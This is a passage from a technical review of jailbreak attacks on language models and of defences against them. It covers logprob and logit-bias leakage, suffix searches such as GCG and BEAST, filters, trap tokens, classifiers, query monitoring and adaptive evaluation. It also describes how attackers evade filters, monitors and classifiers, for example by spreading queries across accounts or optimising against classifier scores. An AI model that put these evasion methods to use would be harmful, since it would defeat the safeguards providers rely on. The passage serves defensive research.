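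Companies that host open-weight models vary more. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers and 500 models. They counted each model served by each provider as one endpoint, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned 5 to 20 logprobs per token. These included models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. They collected logprobs every hour from hosts including Fireworks (14 endpoints) and Nebius (36 endpoints).

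### Two features that gave away more than a list

Providers restricted logprobs before they began to withdraw them. OpenAI's API once let customers combine logprobs with an option to repeat the prompt in the response, which gave them a logprob for every token of the prompt. Because the prompt could contain any text, including a target string, this allowed forced scoring. OpenAI ended the combination in 2023 but kept each option on its own.

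The second feature was logit bias, a constant added to a token's logit, which Sitawarin and colleagues used to score suffixes on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers use it, for example, to keep a model's output in a required format. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues combined it with logprobs to recover the logits of tokens that would never otherwise appear in a top-five list.

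Suppose a caller adds 13 to the logit of "Sure", and the interface then gives "Sure" a logprob of −0.313 and "Sorry" a logprob of −1.313. "Sure" is now ahead by 1, so without the added 13 it would be 12 behind:

original difference = (logprob of "Sure" − logprob of "Sorry") − bias = 1 − 13 = −12

Each query to a top-five interface can compare four tokens with one reference token in this way. Carlini and colleagues used these comparisons to learn about the model itself.

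A model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers, the hidden state, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. If it had only two numbers, every list of logits would be a mixture of the same two fixed lists, so a third list would add no new information. The researchers collected the logits for many random prompts until new lists stopped adding information. The number of lists collected by then is the length of the hidden state, which companies often keep secret. The last layer's weights can also be calculated from the same data, up to a transformation that the outputs can't reveal.

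The researchers recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state for under $200, and OpenAI confirmed the length. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the weights afterwards. They saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing this one layer.

The researchers say OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack. This is consistent with the March 2024 change that ended the logit-bias attack by Sitawarin and colleagues. A restriction meant to protect a company's trade secrets can therefore also remove the score that jailbreak attackers use to guide their search.

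Withholding logprobs while keeping logit bias would not have prevented the attack, because a caller can still find a token's logit by adjusting its bias until the model outputs that token. The researchers' most precise version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when logprobs were available.

Researchers disagreed about whether providers should change their interfaces. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports a similar finding from the same month but concludes that the benefits to users outweigh the harm to providers, partly because customers can use the method to check whether a provider has changed its model.

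Logprobs can also reveal information about the input, which is a reason to withhold them that is unrelated to jailbreaks. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* describes an attack that uses them to reconstruct a hidden prompt, such as a developer's confidential instructions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest logits were enough to predict details of an input that the question hadn't asked about, with better-than-chance accuracy from as few as 100 examples.

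### What withholding takes from an attacker

Without logprobs, an attacker must estimate probabilities from sampled answers, which is slow. Withholding logprobs most hinders searches that had a usable signal from the start, such as the random search on GPT-4 Turbo that began from a handwritten template.

Some newer attacks use logprobs without searching for a suffix. In *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score how safe a text is, using answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to harmful requests. At each position in the target's answer, their attack takes the target's most likely tokens and lowers the chance of sampling those that the small model scores as safe. It needs no forced scoring, because it only uses alternatives to the answer's tokens.

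The October 2026 paper includes tests on two commercial models, using the logprobs they expose. The percentages below are the share of responses with no refusal phrase.

| Model | Requests | GCG | Reward stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AdvBench | 52.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | HarmBench | 35.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 10.2 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 8.5 | 15.5 |

The attack beat GCG in every row, but the GPT-4o results are weak evidence of real harm. A model rated the severity of the answers from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.21 on AdvBench, close to the minimum, and 2.39 on HarmBench. Both target models are also much older than those OpenAI now sells as its best. The attack couldn't run through GPT-6 Astra's interface, which doesn't return the probabilities the attack needs.

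Providers first stopped letting users look up the probability of a token of their choice, which was the most valuable information for a search like BEAST. They later withdrew top-k lists, which mainly affects attacks that start from a strong handwritten prompt or steer the answer as the model generates it.

### What withholding leaves in place

The Claude models have never returned logprobs, but Andriushchenko and colleagues still jailbroke versions up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by writing the start of the answer. Brůna and colleagues almost always failed with a similar method on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. Since neither generation returned logprobs, withholding them can't explain the improvement. Better safety training or other safeguards are more likely causes.

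Transfer and text-only attacks don't need the target's probabilities. For example, conversations found on gpt-oss-120b often worked on GPT-5, which returned no logprobs.

Withholding probabilities gives almost no protection to models with public weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and compute every probability. If the model is too large for an attacker's own computer, a host that refuses to return logprobs only makes the attacker pay to rent or buy hardware.

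### What customers and auditors lose

Logprobs are an easy way to measure how sure a model is. In Dong's example, a model has to label a lukewarm restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral. It chooses "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, a probability of 97.9%, while "Positive" has 0.8% and "Negative" 0.4%. A developer could accept any label above 90% and send the rest to a person. Dong also suggests using logprobs for autocomplete, and for checking whether an answer fits the documents that a system retrieved. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes losing this last kind of check after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

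One substitute for logprobs is to ask the model how confident it is. Earlier research found such statements overconfident and recommended logprobs instead, but Hsiao argues that this advice no longer holds for newer models. Hsiao compared the two methods on four OpenAI models that return logprobs, using the models to judge written summaries. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the quality of stated confidence depended less on how much human raters agreed about the task than the quality of logprob scores did.

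The wording of the question affects calibration. Hsiao's prompt warns the model that it has been overconfident and asks it to argue for both answers before choosing. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from about 9 percentage points to under 4. Stated confidence can therefore replace logprobs for some judging tasks, but not for autocomplete, which needs the next-token probabilities.

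Outside auditors have fewer substitutes for logprobs. Customers and regulators who test a model usually assume that the provider will keep serving it, but the provider can change it without notice. Chauvin and colleagues detect changes by sending the single letter "x" and reading the logprobs of one output token. Identical requests return slightly different logprobs, so the method averages ten readings from each of two periods. It then checks whether the two averages differ by more than they would if the same readings were regrouped at random.

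The researchers compared this logprob method with two that use only text, on 290 altered versions of five open models. The logprob method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a method based on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compares longer responses to 25 prompts. The error margins of the first two scores overlap, but the logprob method could detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra method could detect it only once about 6% were removed.

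The difference in cost is far larger. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling from one endpoint costs $0.14 with logprobs, $146 with the longer responses and $332 with the algebra questions. For the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the yearly totals are about $26, $27,600 and $62,700. In over four months of monitoring, they found 11 likely changes across 71 endpoints at the host Chutes and 9 across the 14 at Fireworks. The method can't show whether a change made the model less safe, but an auditor can use it to decide when to repeat a safety test.

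Other audits need forced scoring, which is even harder to get. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) studies how parts of an AI agent's context affect the actions it chooses, but none of the closed models it tried offered the forced scoring it needed. On GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it instead asked whether an action was justified and compared the logprobs of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer. Other closed models refused the request or returned nothing usable. Even this weaker test lost five cases on GPT-4o-mini because "yes" or "no" was missing from the list of alternatives.

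A provider could withhold logprobs from the public and still give them to approved auditors. OpenAI already limits some cybersecurity and biology models to approved organisations. Auditors would keep a cheap way to detect changes to a model, but they would need permission from the company they were auditing.

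## Which other defences reduce these attacks?

Besides withholding logprobs, providers can filter or rewrite the finished prompt, train the model to resist adversarial suffixes, monitor how customers use the service, and check the model's answers. Researchers have tested most of these defences against GCG, but only a few against BEAST.

### Filtering unlikely text

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so that all of those requests pass. A second version blocks a prompt if any 10-token window in it is too unlikely. On five open models, at most 1% of GCG's prompts passed either version.

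A suffix sampled from the model is much harder for a perplexity filter to catch than a GCG suffix. As an invented example, suppose a 10-token request has an average logprob of −3, which gives a perplexity of exp(3), or about 20. If GCG adds 20 tokens that average −11, the whole prompt averages −(10 × 3 + 20 × 11) / 30 = −8.33, for a perplexity of about 4,160. If BEAST instead adds 40 tokens that the model proposed, with an average of −4, the whole prompt averages −3.8, for a perplexity of about 45. A threshold of 200 would block the GCG prompt but not the BEAST prompt. Some real BEAST suffixes do exceed the threshold, because the search sometimes keeps an unlikely token.

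Sadasivan and colleagues tested BEAST on Vicuna-7B with the same kind of threshold. The filter lowered the success rate from 89% to 70% with one minute of search and from 96% to 70% with two, so the second minute didn't help against the filter. The success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, fell from 46% to 40% with one minute of search. BEAST's search did not account for the filter, so an attacker who knew about it could probably do better than 70%.

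Averaging perplexity over the whole prompt can also hide unlikely tokens among many ordinary ones. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 71% to 9% but left the random-search attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues at 77%, probably because that attack uses a long handwritten template. If the 20 unlikely tokens above were in a prompt with 400 ordinary ones, the prompt's perplexity would be only 29, lower than the BEAST prompt's.

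Filtering text in short windows stops some attacks much better than others. The word-pair filter by Boreiko and colleagues, which checks eight tokens at a time, cut the average success rate of random search across ten models from 89% to 0%. GCG's success rate fell from 28% to about 1%. (The paper prints an average of 9% for GCG, but its ten individual results average 0.9%.) BEAST's fell only from 10% to 9%.

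These figures are for attacks that ignored the filter. When Boreiko and colleagues changed the searches to accept only tokens that pass it, GCG recovered to 24% and random search to 82%. The earlier *Baseline Defenses* study made the filter look stronger. It added a perplexity penalty to GCG's loss, and the search rarely found text that both broke the model and had low perplexity. The later result suggests that this failure was due to a weak search rather than a strong filter.

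A stricter threshold helps, but it blocks more ordinary text. With a threshold that passes 95% of natural text instead of 99.9%, the adapted random search struggled to exceed 25% success on Llama-2-7B. The *Baseline Defenses* filters wrongly blocked 6% of ordinary instructions on average, or 9% when they checked text in windows. The word-pair filter, built mostly from English text, rejected 0.3% of HarmBench requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish.

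Perplexity filters do not catch fluent jailbreaks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 readable jailbreak prompts from public sources on six open models. The perplexity filter detected none of them in 3,000 trials.

### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

A suffix search optimises an exact sequence of tokens, so a small change to the prompt can stop the suffix from working. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. In tests by Du and colleagues, it cut GCG's success on Vicuna-13B from 71% to 2%. It also added an average of 39 seconds per request, because the model has to answer every copy.

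Erase-and-Check fits BEAST's design even more closely. It deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the suffix is no longer than the limit, one of these versions is the bare request. Pratap and colleagues explain that the defence is therefore guaranteed, on average, to detect attacked requests at least as often as its filter detects the bare ones. This guarantee holds however the attacker found the suffix, but it does not cover jailbreaks that reword the request itself.

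Covering BEAST's default 40 tokens takes 41 checks per prompt, and each check can wrongly flag a harmless prompt. If each did so independently 1% of the time, 34% of harmless prompts would be blocked.

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refused harmless prompts under 16 defences, using prompts from the XSTest benchmark, many of which sound dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8% of them with no defence and 47% with Erase-and-Check. The same defence raised refusals on Qwen3.5-4B only from 2.4% to 2.8%, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

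Having a model paraphrase each prompt was the most effective rewriting method in that comparison. It reduced the average success of nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 34% to 0.7%. But Llama then refused 33% of the harmless prompts, and the quality score of its answers fell from 68% to 36%. The nine attacks didn't include BEAST, and GCG failed on every request even without a defence.

### Training against the attack

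Sadasivan and colleagues also tried to make Vicuna-7B resist BEAST by training it further. They ran the attack on 100 HarmBench requests and duplicated the resulting prompts to make 500 training examples, each paired with one of ten stock refusals. In some runs they added 500 ordinary prompts so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They then ran BEAST on the trained model.

In a second experiment, BEAST added one token to each prompt, the model trained on the lengthened prompts, and the cycle repeated with BEAST attacking the updated model. The table gives the best result for each setting. "Clean prompts answered" is the share of ordinary prompts that the model did not refuse, so higher is better.

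| Training | Examples | BEAST success | Clean prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the attack | attacked prompts only | 15% | 98% |
| after the attack | attacked and ordinary prompts | 35% | 1% |
| alternating with the attack | attacked prompts only | 39% | 9% |
| alternating with the attack | attacked and ordinary prompts | 45% | 98% |

The last column is inconsistent between the two experiments. In the alternating experiment, ordinary examples kept the model useful, as one would expect. In the other, the model trained only on refusals answered almost everything, while adding ordinary prompts to the training produced a model that answered almost nothing. The two figures may be swapped, or "1.0%" may be a misprint for a proportion of 1.0, meaning 100%.

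It is therefore unclear whether the model with the best result, 15% attack success, still answered ordinary prompts. If it answered 98% of them, the training worked well, but if it answered 1%, it had mostly learned to refuse. The training examples also came from only 100 requests, and the test used the same attack as the training.

Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. In image classification, the training that gave meaningful robustness generated new attacks during training, and it protected only against the kinds of attack it generated. The alternating experiment follows this principle, but BEAST's success rate was still 39% or more. The training by Qi and colleagues, which used no suffixes, halved GCG's success rate on one benchmark.

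### Setting traps for the search

TrapSuffix, which a later version of the paper calls Snare, tries to mislead the search. Before training, the developer picks 100 trap tokens that are rare in ordinary text. The training program then compares harmful requests followed by random suffixes with the same requests and suffixes after a trap token has replaced one of the original tokens. It adjusts the model towards several goals at once:

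- The target string should look more likely with the trap token than without it, so that the search keeps the token.
- The target should still be unlikely in absolute terms, so that keeping the token doesn't produce a harmful answer.
- GCG's gradient should rank trap tokens among the best replacements.
- With a trap token present, the model should give a harmless answer that contains no refusal. An attacker who only checks for refusal phrases will then stop too early.
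- Answers to ordinary instructions should stay the same.

The program enforces the first goal with a margin of 0.42. For example, if the target has a loss of 2.5 after a random suffix, the loss with the trap token should be at most 2.08. If it is 2.3, the penalty is 2.3 − 2.5 + 0.42 = 0.22.

The attacker's search then either settles on trap tokens and the attack fails, or it finds a working suffix that contains them, which lets the provider recognise the prompt. During GCG searches, the target's loss fell further from its starting value on the trained models than on the originals, although the attacks mostly failed. The defence deliberately uses the fact that a low loss does not guarantee a successful attack.

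Du and colleagues tested five suffix attacks on three models with 100 requests each. Average success fell from 53% to 1%. (The abstract says "below 0.01%", but the table gives the average as a proportion, 0.01.) The 1% excludes successful attacks whose suffix contained a trap token, which the study counts as defended. In total, 124 of the 1,500 attempts (about 8%) produced harmful answers. The tracing step caught 109 of these, including all 91 from one attack but only 18 of the 33 from the other four.

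The tracing rule may also flag harmless prompts. A single trap token is enough to mark a prompt, and the suggested method for choosing the threshold only ensures that at least 80% of ordinary prompts fall at or below it.

The study didn't test BEAST, which could avoid the traps. BEAST samples tokens that have a high probability after the request, and trap tokens are rare by design, so it would seldom sample one. Consistent with this, an attack that uses a small language model to pre-select candidates succeeded five times, and tracing detected only one of the five. The gradient part of the training would also have no direct effect on BEAST, which doesn't use gradients.

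The tests against attackers who know about the defence were small. GCG failed on all 25 requests to Qwen2.5-7B, even when it avoided every trap token or ran for 4,000 steps. But GCG succeeded on only 28% of requests to the original model, so about 7 successes in 25 would be expected without the defence. Zero successes in 25 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

TrapSuffix adds only 16 MB of memory. Most scores on general benchmarks changed little, though a few fell by about four points. Because the defence works by changing the model's weights, it can't protect an open model from someone who has the original version.

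### Watching for a search in progress

A direct BEAST search is easy to notice because it sends the provider thousands of prompts that begin with the same words. A provider that logs queries could look for this pattern without reading any answers.

There seems to be no published measurement of how reliably providers could detect it. The closest evidence is from conversations, where Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps a running score. The score rises with each turn that looks harmful and falls with each harmless one, though never below zero, and the monitor stops the conversation when the score passes a limit. It missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks because the attackers had split their goal into turns that each looked innocent.

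A suffix search should be easier to detect with this method, because each query adds a small piece of the same kind of evidence. If each near-identical query added 0.1 and the limit were 3, the alarm would sound after 30 queries, early in BEAST's first round of scoring. However, a company that runs one set of instructions over thousands of documents would trigger the same alarm, so a real monitor would need further signals. For example, *Baseline Defenses* suggests using perplexity filters to help identify malicious users instead of blocking prompts outright.

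Attackers could also make a search less visible by spreading it over several accounts, or by first discarding most candidates on their own model, as GCQ does. A transfer attack may need only 20 prompts per request. No provider monitors open models that people run on their own machines.

### Checking the request and the answer

A separate classifier can check the model's answer before the user sees it. This check doesn't depend on how the attacker found the prompt or how readable the suffix is. A classifier can instead check the request. Du and colleagues tested three classifiers in both positions against the same five attacks on three models.

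| Defence | Success when it checks the request | Success when it checks the answer | Average delay for checking the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53% | 53% | – |
| Llama Guard | 26% | 25% | 0.4 seconds |
| WildGuard | under 1% | 1% | 2.2 seconds |
| GuardReasoner | under 1% | 1% | 12.3 seconds |

The two stronger classifiers did about as well as TrapSuffix, and they blocked the harmful answers instead of tracing some of them afterwards. Checking the request worked slightly better than checking the answer, probably because suffix attacks leave the harmful request in plain words. Each classifier adds delay and needs at least 14 GB of memory. The comparison doesn't show how many harmless conversations each one would interrupt.

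Llama Guard's weak result is consistent with a separate test, in which the original version missed 52% of the successful jailbreaks among answers that Boreiko and colleagues labelled by hand. At that miss rate, it would reduce a 53% attack success rate to about 28%, close to the 25% that Du and colleagues measured. Llama Guard 2 missed only 13% but wrongly flagged 10% of the answers that people judged not to be jailbreaks.

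Classifiers can leak scores that help an attacker, as OpenAI's moderation service did to Hayase and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the confidence scores of four prompt-injection detectors and got past three of them more than 90% of the time. A classifier that returns only "allowed" or "blocked" gives an attacker less information.

Providers can also use harmful answers to find the prompts that caused them. The monitoring method in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) first checks each answer with OpenAI's moderation service. If the answer is harmful, it separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it on ten other harmful requests. This could expose a suffix built to work on many requests, like BEAST's shared suffixes, but it may miss one tuned to a single request. It also misses any jailbreak whose answer the first check wrongly passes.

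### How to test a defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Defences therefore need to be tested against attackers who adapt to them. For monitors, *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) defines an adaptive attacker as one who queries the monitor, or a stand-in for it, while building the prompt, and is rewarded for evading it.

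Developers should state what access they assume the attacker has, then test their defence against an attacker with more. For example, they should test a defence for a text-only service against a search that can read token probabilities, because the provider may later expose them or an attacker may find another way to estimate them. The table gives a stronger test for each defence.

| Defence | Weak test | Stronger test |
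|---|---|---|
| withholding logprobs | searches that need logprobs | the same searches with logprobs, and prompts transferred from open models |
| perplexity filter | suffixes from a search that ignores the filter | a search that drops every candidate the filter would block |
| training on attacked prompts | the attack used in training | a different search, such as RAILS, run on the trained model |
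| TrapSuffix | GCG | BEAST, with trap tokens excluded |
| answer classifier | finished prompts | a search that also uses the classifier's scores |

Researchers disagree about whether a defence counts if it only makes attacks take more computation. *Baseline Defenses* argues that it does, since GCG already takes a lot. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary hardware. Boreiko and colleagues found that their random search took about 4.5 times as much computation against a filter based on Llama-2's own perplexity as against the word-pair filter, but it succeeded on 62% of requests either way. Making attacks take more computation is more useful to a provider that can charge for queries and notice them than to the developer of an open model.

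The test should also include harmless prompts. In the comparison by Mia and colleagues, a classifier called Prompt Guard stopped all nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B but also blocked every harmless prompt.
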